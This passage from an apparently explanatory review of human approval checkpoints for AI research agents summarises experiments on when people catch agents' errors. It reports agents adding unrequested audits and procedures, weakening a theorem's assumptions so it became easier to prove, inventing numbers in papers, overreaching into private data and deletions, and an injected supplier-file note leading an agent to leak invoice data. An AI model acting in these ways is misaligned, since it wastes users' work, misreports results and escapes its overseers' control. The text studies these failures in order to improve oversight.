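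Early guidance alone raised the mean score by 0.25 and late guidance alone by 1.05. If these effects added up, a schedule with both would score about 5.3, close to the every-stage schedule's 5.19. The six-point schedule's score of 7.27 is surprisingly high, but it comes from eight finished papers. The every-stage and six-point schedules together had 12 acceptances in 20 projects, compared with 5 in 10 for the three gates. These results suggest that good guidance improves papers, but they give little reason to prefer six stops to three. The more relevant result for a user with limited time is that the three gates led to as many accepted papers as stopping at all 23 stages.

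### How the papers were scored

*AutoResearchClaw* does not say who or what scored the papers in the main comparison. For T10, the scores came from the system's own final quality review, where some schedules also inserted guidance. If the other scores also came from that review, the guidance could have affected the scoring as well as the paper. The four schedules known to include guidance at the final review all averaged above 5, while the two known to lack it averaged 4.03 and 4.28. An outside reviewer who did not know which schedule had produced each paper could separate the two effects.

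A separate test shows that papers with invented results can also be accepted. When the developers switched off the check that traces every number to an experiment, the number of accepted papers rose from three to five out of ten. They inspected the five by hand and found that three contained values that did not appear in any record.

The developers also compared the unattended and six-point schedules on 25 topics with a clearer scoring method. Two AI reviewers graded the experimental work against a detailed list of criteria, and the developers had large disagreements judged again. On a scale from 0 to 1, guidance raised the overall score from 0.596 to 0.648, a much smaller gain than in the main comparison. The score for analysing results rose from 0.442 to 0.523, while the score for running the code rose only from 0.562 to 0.578. This supports the view that guidance helps agents draw sound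 conclusions, but provides little evidence that it makes experiments run successfully.

### Running the project again

Instead of asking a person for approval, a user could run the project several times and keep the best paper. The developers tested this separately on the same ten topics, with three unattended runs each. At least one run per topic produced a finished paper, and the best papers averaged 5.62, compared with single-run averages of 5.03 with human approval at three gates and 5.19 with approval at every stage.

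Only three of the ten papers were accepted, though, compared with five for each of those schedules. The three accepted papers must have averaged more than 7, because the overall average was 5.62 and the other seven scored below 5. Repetition therefore produced a few good papers but left most topics below the threshold. The comparison is rough because the two tests followed different protocols.

A run costs about $3 to $15, so three cost $9 to $45, which may be less than an expert charges for an hour. Evaluations of checkpoints should therefore compare them with extra runs that cost the same amount. But extra runs may not correct a misread goal, since all three may misread it in the same way.

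### A question fixed in advance

None of the seven schedules tested approval of the research question, because each topic came with a question, a dataset and a list of expected results. The agents still had to turn the topic into a specific goal with success criteria at the first stage. Only the every-stage schedule paused for approval at that stage, and most of its extra pauses were plain approvals.

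In the remote-work example, this would be like starting after the manager had decided that the study is about companies. Guidance might then stop the agents from planning too many comparisons or mistaking a correlation for a cause. The experiment cannot show how often the manager would have caught a wrong question, or how much that would have improved the study.

### Researchers at the checkpoints in Agent Laboratory

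Schmidgall and colleagues had human researchers review the work of Agent Laboratory, which can stop after every subtask. The study is early, and the models it used are now far out of date.

For the unattended papers, three OpenAI models each investigated five set questions, such as whether language models are sensitive to word order in multiple-choice tests. Ten volunteer PhD students each rated three of the 15 papers. In the co-pilot test, each researcher produced one paper on a topic of their own and one on a set question. The researchers rated their own papers, and outside researchers also rated those papers.

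The paper doesn't give the number of co-pilot researchers. The averages for each type of topic are all multiples of 0.25, and 75% of participants answered an optional question. Both figures would fit four researchers and eight papers.

The co-pilot runs used o1-mini for everything except the literature review, so the table shows the unattended scores for o1-mini as well as the average for all three models.

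| Criterion | Unattended, all models | Unattended, o1-mini | Co-pilot, outside raters | Co-pilot, own ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality (out of 4) | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.75 | 2.13 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.25 | 2.0 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.63 | 2.88 |
| Soundness (out of 4) | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.38 | 2.25 |
| Presentation (out of 4) | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.88 | 2.88 |
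| Contribution (out of 4) | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.13 | 2.0 |
| Overall (out of 10) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.38 | 4.13 |

Outside raters gave the co-pilot papers 0.58 points more overall. Scores rose for quality, soundness, clarity and presentation but hardly changed for significance and contribution, perhaps because reviewing finished subtasks helps people correct the methods and writing without making the research question more important. Outside raters scored papers lower for significance when researchers chose their own topic (2.0) than when they worked on a set question (2.5).

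The gain may not come entirely from human judgement. A co-pilot researcher could have the agents repeat a subtask, so some papers benefited from extra attempts. Different people may also have rated the two sets of papers, and with so few researchers, one generous rater could shift the averages noticeably. Even the co-pilot papers scored well below 5.85, the average for papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

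The co-pilot researchers gave lower ratings than the PhD students on another set of questions. They rated the experiments in their own papers 2.38 out of 5, while the PhD students had rated those in unattended papers by the same model 3.2. For the usefulness of the tool, the ratings were 3.75 and 4.3. Schmidgall and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the difficulty of getting the agents to carry out the researchers' exact plans. A person with a particular study in mind may also notice departures from it that an outside reader would miss.

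Schmidgall and colleagues also had a language model review the unattended papers. It gave them an average of 6.1 out of 10, compared with 3.8 from the human raters. That 2.3-point error is four times the apparent benefit of co-pilot mode. Newer models may be better reviewers, but experiments on checkpoints still need human ratings to validate the automated scores.

### Newer comparisons

No published experiment appears to have compared approval schedules with live researchers making the decisions. The closest newer study, *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), tested a later version of HLER, the system for empirical economics. This version keeps the gates at the research question and at publication, and adds one at the causal argument.

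Three experts judged the results of 100 runs with the three gates and 100 without, all using the same language model and four datasets. The main reported failure rate was 16% with the gates and 72% without. However, the gated version also used fixed, reproducible code to prepare the data and calculate the estimates, while in the other version the language model wrote that code. Another 80 runs suggest that the gates and the fixed code each helped.

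The 16% is hard to reconcile with the other results. The experts found that 35% of the gated runs lacked a credible argument for cause and effect, so at least that many had a fault. The 16% may exclude runs in which a gate withheld approval, since the experiment treated that decision as a possible outcome. Without the gates, at least 71% of runs had a fault, because that many failed the test that reported results be consistent with the calculations. The new design may therefore have roughly halved the share of faulty runs rather than cutting it by three-quarters. It could also have kept some bad papers from publication without improving them, which is a useful but different benefit.

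The largest difference was on population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where the headline failure rate was 16% with the gates and 88% without. For a survey of older Chinese adults, the rate was 20% with the gates and 64% without. Zhu and colleagues had predicted that their design would help most with data unfamiliar to the language model. The result for the registers fits that prediction, but fixed code could also be especially helpful with unusual data, whoever approves the plan. Zhu and colleagues did not vary the number or timing of the gates, or measure how much time or attention people gave to each decision.

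In *PaperClaw*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest that human steering mainly rescues projects that get stuck. They compared one unattended paper with one that a person had steered. They report in the text that both scored 7.0 out of 10, but their table lists the unattended paper at 6.5. A third paper, from an unattended run that never measured anything, scored 3.0. These results illustrate the claim but don't test it, because there were so few papers, all on different topics and scored by a language model.

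If steering mainly rescues weak runs, its benefit to quality should shrink as agents improve. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that 91.9% of the papers from its unattended system passed the ScholarPeer reviewing system. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 25% for unattended papers in *AutoResearchClaw*, because the systems, topics and reviewers differ. Still, it shows that a weak unattended baseline from early 2026 may already be a poor guide to current systems.

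*When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026), a case study of researchers using agents to develop algorithms for chip design, gives some idea of what live guidance involves. In one project, 4 of the 16 interventions selected for study cut back reviews or other procedures that the agents had added. The agents and the software directing them sometimes required another audit before continuing. Human guidance can also be wrong, as one of the researchers' technical suggestions did not improve the results.

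Partway through another project, the agents added restrictions that made a theorem easier to prove but meant it no longer addressed the intended problem. The researchers rejected the restrictions without suggesting a proof.

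## Experiments on people reviewing agents' plans and actions

Several experiments with real people as reviewers provide rough values for two quantities in the cost-benefit formula: the chance that a reviewer catches an error and the chance that a reviewer spoils good work.

### Six everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who supervised an assistant that writes a plan and then carries it out step by step. Everyone did the same six tasks in a simulation. The language model (GPT-3.5, which is now very old) had written a correct plan for three tasks and a flawed plan for the other three. Participants earned a small bonus for each good plan and each correct result.

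The researchers varied participants' involvement in planning and in execution separately. About half the participants could edit the plan before the assistant acted on it, by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, and the rest had to accept the plan as it was. Within each half, some participants checked every action and could correct it, while others let the assistant run on its own. This produced four groups of 60 to 64 people.

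He and colleagues scored each plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant it covered every requirement with all the necessary details. The table gives the average scores and the percentage of correct results. Where the two editing groups' average scores differed, it gives a range.

| Task | Plan score, unedited | Plan score, edited | Correct, no involvement | Correct, checked actions only | Correct, edited plan only | Correct, both |
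| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Pay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

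Editing improved only one of the three flawed plans. The plan for the currency task put two required transactions into one step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so it skipped the second transaction unless someone split the step. The tutorial explained this rule and the interface had a button for splitting steps, yet only 10 to 13% of the people who could edit the plan got a correct result.

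Editing hardly changed the score of the credit card plan, which lacked a step for looking up the full card number. The repair plan had an unnecessary last step, and its score fell slightly after editing. All three correct plans also got worse on average. The drop was clearest in the alarm task, where correct results fell from 95% to 75% among people who did not check the actions. Deletions were the most common change (394, compared with 183 additions), so some people may have removed details that the assistant needed.

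Checking actions helped most with the trip task, where the plan was correct but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Among people who could not edit the plan, checking the actions raised the share who got a correct result from 6% to 23%. Averaged over all six tasks, the four groups did not differ significantly in how often they got a correct result.

### Plausible plans and misplaced trust

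He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated if the person trusted a perfect plan or distrusted an imperfect one. In the two groups that could not edit the plans, participants trusted imperfect plans about as often as perfect ones, at a rate of about 87% for each.

Editing the plans did not improve calibration, which averaged about 50% in all four groups. He and colleagues suggest that the plans were persuasive because they were clearly structured and covered most of the request. One participant found planning difficult and mostly left the plans unchanged because "they looked fine".

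The measure is somewhat harsh. The flawed credit card plan produced a correct result 78% of the time without any help, so people who trusted it were usually right about the outcome. The perfect trip plan failed 94% of the time when the assistant ran unattended. Reviewers could not have predicted that failure from the plan, because it did not show how the assistant would carry out each step. The currency plan is a fairer test because it always failed unless somebody changed it, but 80 to 89% of the people who could not edit it trusted it.

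Editing plans also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and checking actions increased effort. People who edited plans were less confident in the plans, and people who checked actions were less confident in the execution. They got no better at telling good plans from bad ones, so their lower confidence did not help them single out bad plans.

None of the plans misread what the user wanted, and spotting the currency error required knowing how the software worked. A manager may find it much easier to notice that a study is about the wrong kind of productivity. The low correction rate in the currency task therefore suggests that reviewers can miss errors in technical plans, but it is a poor estimate of how often people would catch a wrong goal.

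### Explanations, revisions and visible assumptions

A reviewer might do better with an explanation of the plan or a chance to revise it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, tested both in a preliminary study with 30 people. The plans were for a robot with two grippers to move balls between rooms. Some came from a conventional planning program that was always right, and the rest came from GPT-4o, which was wrong half the time.

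Without extra help, participants correctly accepted or rejected 76% of GPT-4o's plans, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They misjudged the rest even though the goal was unambiguous and they could check each step against it.

With explanations, the figure rose to 88%. However, participants learned from the explanations whether the plan was right, and what any error was, before they decided. The result therefore shows that people usually follow a correct verdict, but not that they would benefit from a model's own defence of its plan, which could be wrong in the same way as the plan.

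In the revision test, participants chose one of two lines from which the model should rewrite the plan, then judged the new version. They judged 69% of these plans correctly, a slightly smaller share than without revision. Their trust after the revision averaged 4.45 out of 7, compared with 3.85 for the ordinary GPT-4o planner. Neither difference was statistically significant, but Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the model would correct itself. Many approval checkpoints let the user ask for changes, and a user who has asked for one revision may read the next version less critically.

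Showing people the agent's assumptions seems more promising, but the evidence is mixed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. When they used the usual step-by-step record, they missed small errors that had serious consequences. When they used a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

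Waypoint, the planning tool built by Felder and colleagues, also lists the agent's assumptions and marks which ones rest on evidence from the code. Sixteen developers planned one software feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex. With Waypoint, they made more comments about what the software should do and how to test it, and fewer about how the plan was presented. They also took longer and reported feeling more in control and more ready to approve the plan.

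Better comments are a good sign, but the experiment did not include planted errors, so the greater readiness to approve could reflect either a better understanding of the plan or the same unfounded confidence that appeared in the other study. Waypoint also treats an assumption as accepted unless the developer rejects it. This spares developers many confirmations, but it makes it impossible to tell whether anyone read an accepted assumption.

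### Researchers editing plans for their own projects

The participants in these studies worked on assigned tasks. For *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) instead asked 16 researchers in computer science or related fields, 14 of them PhD students, to use open questions from their own projects. Cocoa puts an agent's plan inside the researcher's project document. Researchers can edit each step, assign it to the agent or do it themselves, correct the agent's output, and then change the rest of the plan.

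Each researcher also used a chat window with the same agent and the same access to academic papers, but without the editable plan. They spent about 25 minutes with each system and rated both on a scale from 1 to 5. The median rating for steering was 4 with Cocoa and 3 with chat, a significant difference, and no participant rated Cocoa lower than chat. The rating for ease of use was 4 with Cocoa and 4.5 with chat, not a significant difference. Both systems received 3.5 for usefulness and insight.

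The researchers could direct the agent more easily with Cocoa, but they did not find its output more useful. No outside experts judged the output, so the study can't show whether better steering led to better research. The study also tested Cocoa as a whole, including the ability to correct results during the work, so the editable plan may not be the only reason steering was easier.

The researchers edited about a third of the 86 plan steps and reassigned 15 of them. A typical step returned 13 papers, topics or other items, of which they removed about 2. They may have left the rest alone because it was good or because they did not examine it closely. They were more active than when using chat, spending 34% of the session just reading the agent's output, compared with 54%.

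Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa for a week. In the lab they had given most of the steps to the agent, partly to see what it could do. Over the week they kept more steps for themselves, such as reading important papers closely and deciding what was new about an idea. Several changed their plans after early results clarified what they wanted to explore. This supports allowing a brief exploration before a goal is finally approved. It also suggests that even the person who sets the goal may not know exactly what they want at the start.

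### What Magentic-UI's tests can show about joint planning

Two relevant tests used Magentic-UI, a system that shows the user an editable plan before it starts work. In the first, Mozannar and colleagues gave it 162 questions that required searching the web or working with files. It answered 30.3% correctly on its own and 51.9% with help from a simulated user.

The simulated user could comment on the plan, help when the agents got stuck, and answer the question itself if they did not produce an answer. It had notes on each question, including a human-written solution plan, but was instructed to give only indirect guidance. It supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks, which could account for much of the 21.6-point gain. Mozannar and colleagues did not test help with planning alone, so the result provides little evidence about the value of an editable plan.

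In the second test, which had no comparison group, 12 people supervised three errands at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. Seven of them edited plans before the agents started, usually to add their own preferences. Another participant said they were lenient with the plans because they did not yet understand how the system worked.

One participant noticed that the agent was looking for aquarium prices somewhere other than the official website, and decided to trust it anyway. Another saw that it had found only five of the six recipes and considered that good enough. A reviewer can therefore notice an error and still let it through because correcting it seems like too much trouble or because it seems unimportant. Experiments that measure only whether people notice errors will overestimate the benefit of a checkpoint.

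Five participants wanted more clarifying questions when a task was underspecified. If restaurant recommendations depended on the user's budget, for example, asking about the budget would help more than asking permission to open a website. Six participants saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart.

### Rules in advance or a prompt for each action

People could avoid repeated prompts by setting rules before an agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with approval at run time. The final analysis included 113 people who did not work in the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. In one case of overreach, the assistant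 tried to read the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

The 34 people in the prompts-only group approved or refused each action. In a second group of 44, a language model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. The remaining 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

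The rules gave weaker protection than the prompts. In the initial randomised sample of 94 people, the group with rules blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than the prompts-only group (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2). Only 16 people in that sample had set rules, so Yan recruited more people for that group alone. In the full sample, the gap was 20.1 points. Necessary actions usually went ahead in every group.

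The prompts-only group approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions it saw, or 40%. Some of these approvals were reasonable, since people may welcome an action that exceeds their request. For example, 30 of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. But about a third let it read private messages or permanently delete an old timesheet.

The rules failed mainly because participants postponed the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When later asked about overreaching actions under these rules, they approved 133 of 199 (67%). Only 15 overreaching actions went ahead automatically under an "allow" rule.

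It is not clear why people with rules approved more. They saw no prompts for actions they had already banned, so the remaining requests may have been more acceptable to them. This cannot explain why about 60% of all overreach went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the prompts-only group. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. They also saw fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, but this did not make them more careful. The study took only about 11 minutes, so approval fatigue could still matter over a full working day.

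Some participants also approved actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Participants with rules were asked to approve such an overreaching action 56 times, and they approved it 24 times. People in all three groups still reported a high degree of control, so people's feeling of control is weak evidence that a checkpoint gives them control.

### Approving limits and approving a goal

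Yan's results suggest that approving limits at the start works only if those limits determine what the agents may do. In the self-driving laboratory described earlier, the chemist approved a maximum number of injections and a list of wells, and software enforced both. But a rule such as "ask me before using staff records" leaves the manager to decide later, when the agents are waiting and may have given a plausible reason for the request.

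People have good reasons to avoid firm rules, though. A ban on spending would have stopped the assistant from booking a ride that the user needed. In Yan's study, "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions but also 11 necessary ones. Narrower limits could reduce this problem. For example, the manager could let agents use one anonymised table of support tickets and ban access to all other staff records. People also could not know in advance which bans would block necessary actions. None of the necessary actions involved private information, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for it.

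This uncertainty is one reason goals may differ from permissions. A permission rule covers future actions that nobody has described yet, so people want to be able to decide later. A research question concerns the current project, and the agents need some version of it before they can choose a method. The manager also knows more about why they want the study than about what a particular software tool might do. Approving a goal once could therefore work better than approving permissions once.

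A person can still postpone deciding on a goal by approving a vague one. This is somewhat like an "ask" rule, except that the agents may later make the choice without asking anyone. Yan did not test approval of goals, so the comparison with permissions is inferred from how the two decisions work.

### Approval screens that show consequences

Even a careful reviewer can fail if the approval screen leaves out the relevant facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note in a supplier's file leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The file name and recipient look fine, and the request doesn't show that the report contains data the user wanted to keep private.

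The researchers designed a screen that shows the exact action, a quotation of the user's original restriction, and one statement of how earlier steps connect to the action, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The reviewer can check this statement by opening the record of each step. The reviewer still has to decide whether the action breaks the restriction, because the screen does not show this.

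Hossain and colleagues compared four screens in an experiment with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen. Each person judged six safe requests and six unsafe ones, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Adds the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
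| Adds the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two screens contained the same facts, and the adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence screen (95% credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher), so organising the facts around the consequence may have made no difference. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

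The consequence screen also took about twice as long as the short description, felt more demanding and led people to refuse more safe requests. If a wrong approval and a wrong refusal are equally harmful, these results suggest that the screen reduces the total harm from mistakes only when more than about 16% of requests are unsafe, even without counting the extra time. If a wrong approval is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 2%. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, probably far more than most people would see at work.

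The screen also depends on software that tracks where each file came from. In a separate test, this software flagged 107 of 120 violations. Blocking flagged and uncertain cases cut one agent's harmful actions from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, without any human judgement. A person would therefore be most useful for cases that the software cannot settle.

The same idea could improve a goal checkpoint. The screen could show the manager's original request next to the proposed question and explain what the study would and would not show: "This study compares industries across the country. It will not show whether your company should continue home working." A manager could respond to that more easily than to a list of datasets. But if the orchestrator that misread the request also writes the explanation, it may repeat its mistake.

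### Chances of catching an error and spoiling good work

The studies used different tasks and measures, so their results cannot be averaged. The table puts the most relevant ones side by side.

| Study | What people reviewed | Errors caught | Good work refused or spoiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He and colleagues | A plan with a technical flaw, and three correct plans | 10–13% reached a correct result | At least 7% of correct plans |
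| Chen and colleagues | Robot plans, half of them wrong | 76% of all judgements correct | Included in the 76% |
| Yan, prompts only | Actions during a simulated day | 60% of overreach refused | 6% of necessary actions |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Actions, half of them unsafe | 45% refused | 8% of safe actions |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence screen | The same actions | 76% refused | 14% of safe actions |

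The 7% for spoiled plans follows from the counts that He and colleagues give. People who could edit plans started with 363 correct ones and ended with at most 336 perfect ones. Some of those 336 were probably flawed plans that people had repaired, so the true share of spoiled plans is likely higher.

Reviewers catch some errors, but a designer should not assume that they catch nearly all of them. They also make some plans worse, which matters most when the agent is usually right. As agents improve, a checkpoint could therefore start to lower the average quality of the work, even if reviewers are as careful as before. Editing a plan may be riskier than accepting or rejecting it, because one careless deletion can break a plan that the reviewer meant to approve.

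Most of these participants booked imaginary trips, moved imaginary balls or protected someone else's invoices, rather than doing their own research. The researchers who used Cocoa worked on their own questions, but that study did not measure whether they caught errors. People may pay more attention to their own projects, and they know what they want, but they may also be too attached to an idea to question it.

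*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a design that researchers could adapt to test goal checkpoints. It uses five plans for writing tasks, three of which contain one planted error each. The errors are missing, unnecessary, incorrect or misordered steps. A test of a goal checkpoint would instead need well-made plans that address the wrong question.

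## How well anyone can judge a research question before the work is done

A person who approves a research question may be judging both that it is the question they meant and that the study will turn out well enough to justify the work. The second judgement is a forecast. Researchers have tested such forecasts on research ideas and grant applications, and even experts are weak at them.

### The same ideas before and after the work

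Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out research ideas about language models. Human experts had written 19, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They could change details such as the datasets but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each on the project, and each wrote a short paper.

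Expert reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, then scored the papers and the code. Experts in an earlier study had scored the same ideas before anyone carried them out.

| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
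| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas scored 0.8 points higher overall before the work and 0.6 points lower afterwards, although the later gap was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. Someone choosing ideas by their early scores would have picked mostly AI ideas and gained nothing. This is a problem for approval checkpoints, where the proposals usually come from an AI system.

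The early scores were also poor at separating good ideas from bad ones within each group. The correlation between overall scores before and after the work was done was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. With so few ideas, these figures are imprecise, and a moderate positive relationship is still possible. Reviewers also disagree with each other, which lowers any correlation between two sets of scores.

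Reviewers of the bare ideas often assumed that the method would work, though one admitted that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons, unusual measures and high computing costs that the first reviewers had mostly overlooked. Some faults were detectable without running anything. One AI idea, for example, relied on a dataset that does not exist, which a data check before the checkpoint could have caught.

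A 2024 model wrote the AI ideas, and all the ideas were about prompting language models. Newer models may write ideas that hold up better when carried out. But the reviewers' early scores also predicted little about how the human ideas would turn out, so better models would not necessarily make reviewers better at predicting results.

### Grant scores and later output

Grant reviewers make similar forecasts with more at stake. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ranks applications by percentile, with 0 as the best score. In an analysis of about 137,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, a score about ten percentile points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even after adjusting for the field, the year and the applicant's record.

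Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed data on 102,740 grants with a score of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds applications with worse scores. Among these grants, the score explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. Given one grant with above-median citations and one with below-median citations, the score would identify the more cited one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

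The two results are compatible, because a modest average difference that shows up clearly across 100,000 grants is of little use for predicting how any one of them will turn out. Both analyses cover only applications that received funding, so they don't show how well reviewers reject bad ones. Fang and colleagues note general agreement that reviewers can tell sound applications from seriously flawed ones. They suggest having reviewers identify the top 20% and then choosing among those by lottery.

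The same division of labour may suit a goal checkpoint. A user can usefully reject a confused question, but choosing the most promising of several sound ones, as the researcher did in HLER, may be little better than choosing at random. Panel review can also disadvantage unusual questions. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) point out in *Choose Your Moments* that more novel proposals are less likely to get consistently high ratings, so a funder that averages the ratings is less likely to support them. A single user can back an unusual question without persuading a panel, but nobody else is there to correct a bad choice.

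### Approval before the results exist

The Registered Report is the closest counterpart in ordinary science to an approval checkpoint. A journal reviews the question and the method before the researchers have any results, and promises to publish the study whatever the outcome, provided they follow the plan.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. A plausible reason is that ordinary publishing favours positive results, so researchers leave negative ones unpublished or keep analysing the data until they get a positive one. Researchers may also choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they doubt.

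Soderberg and colleagues (2021), in *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports compared with the standard publishing model*, asked 353 researchers to review pairs of papers drawn from 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparison papers. On a scale of differences from −4 to 4, the Registered Reports scored 0.99 points higher for the rigour of their methods and 0.66 higher for overall quality. The difference for novelty was 0.13, which could easily be due to chance.

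Neither study assigned papers to a format at random, and more careful researchers may prefer Registered Reports. If the format caused the improvement, it did so through early criticism of the methods and the promise to publish. There is no sign that reviewers picked more original questions.

This is a reason to approve the plan along with the question. But cheap runs, like HLER's, make selective reporting tempting, and early approval does not prevent it unless the system reports every study the user approved.

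### What changes with a single user

The reviewers in these studies were specialists, and usually several judged each proposal. A single user with a few minutes is unlikely to predict research quality better than they did.

However, the user may have less need to forecast than a funder, which must choose in advance because it cannot pay for every project. Carrying out the 43 ideas in the study by Si and colleagues took more than 4,000 hours of expert work. When an agent run takes half an hour and costs a few dollars, a user can have the agents investigate three questions and then judge the finished reports. The user still has to read the reports, and this approach doesn't work when each study uses up a sample or requires sending a questionnaire to 200 companies.

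The measure of success may differ too. The manager in the earlier example needs help with a decision, so an unoriginal study that nobody cites could be exactly what they need. Grant reviewers' weak forecasts therefore don't show that the manager would be bad at judging which answer would help.

### Leaving the choice to the agents

If people can hardly predict which questions will lead to good research, letting a system choose its own might not make the research much worse. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* describes five consecutive runs from October 2026 in which an agent chose the question. Humans influenced the topic only through a sentence or two pointing the agent towards societal problems it could study with open data.

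The agent first writes down the three questions that come to mind most readily and marks them as obvious. It then lists at least six recent technologies, works out what each has newly made possible, and looks for people in other fields who could now judge something they could not judge before. From this it writes at least twelve more questions. It puts each one through six checks:

- whether the study really needs the new technology
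- whether somebody has already applied the technology, or another method, to the same problem
- whether the answer follows from definitions or from how the data were produced
- whether public data can verify any judgements that an AI makes
- whether the agent can get access to the technology or its published outputs
- whether each possible answer would change somebody's decision.

The agent searches for earlier work on its top five questions and briefly tries out the top three. It scores every candidate and sends the top five to a second model for criticism, without revealing its scores or its favourite. After considering the criticism, it selects the question with the highest total score for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability.

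The critic made 119 points across the five runs, and the agent adopted 89 of them at least in part. None changed which question the agent chose. The instructions made such a change less likely, because they did not let the agent use the critic's rankings as grounds for accepting or rejecting a candidate.

In every run, the criticism did change how the agent studied the question. In a study of Swiss crops, the agent had planned to calibrate its method and check the results with the same map, so any error in the map would have affected both. The critic's comments led it to use farmers' declarations instead. In a study of wetlands, the agent narrowed its claim from how wet the land is to whether its method agrees with the labels in a published inventory, which changed what would count as an answer. A person who approved the question before the criticism would have approved a different study,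 so a goal checkpoint belongs after the criticism.

All five runs produced a finished paper, but only AI systems judged the papers. Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder each reviewed every paper twice, without seeing the code or data, and gave average overall scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10. Gemini rated all five papers good enough for a workshop, but only three of Muse's ten reviews clearly did. Neither model rated any paper clearly good enough for the main track of a leading venue. They rated the research questions 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5, and 19 of the 20 reviews described the main answer as partly predictable from the study's design.

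Human reviewers might disagree, and could be either more or less favourable. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that AI-written reviews focus too much on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviews do. The runs also weren't compared with runs on questions that people had chosen, so they show that an agent can work without a person choosing the question, but not what is lost or gained by leaving that choice to the agent.

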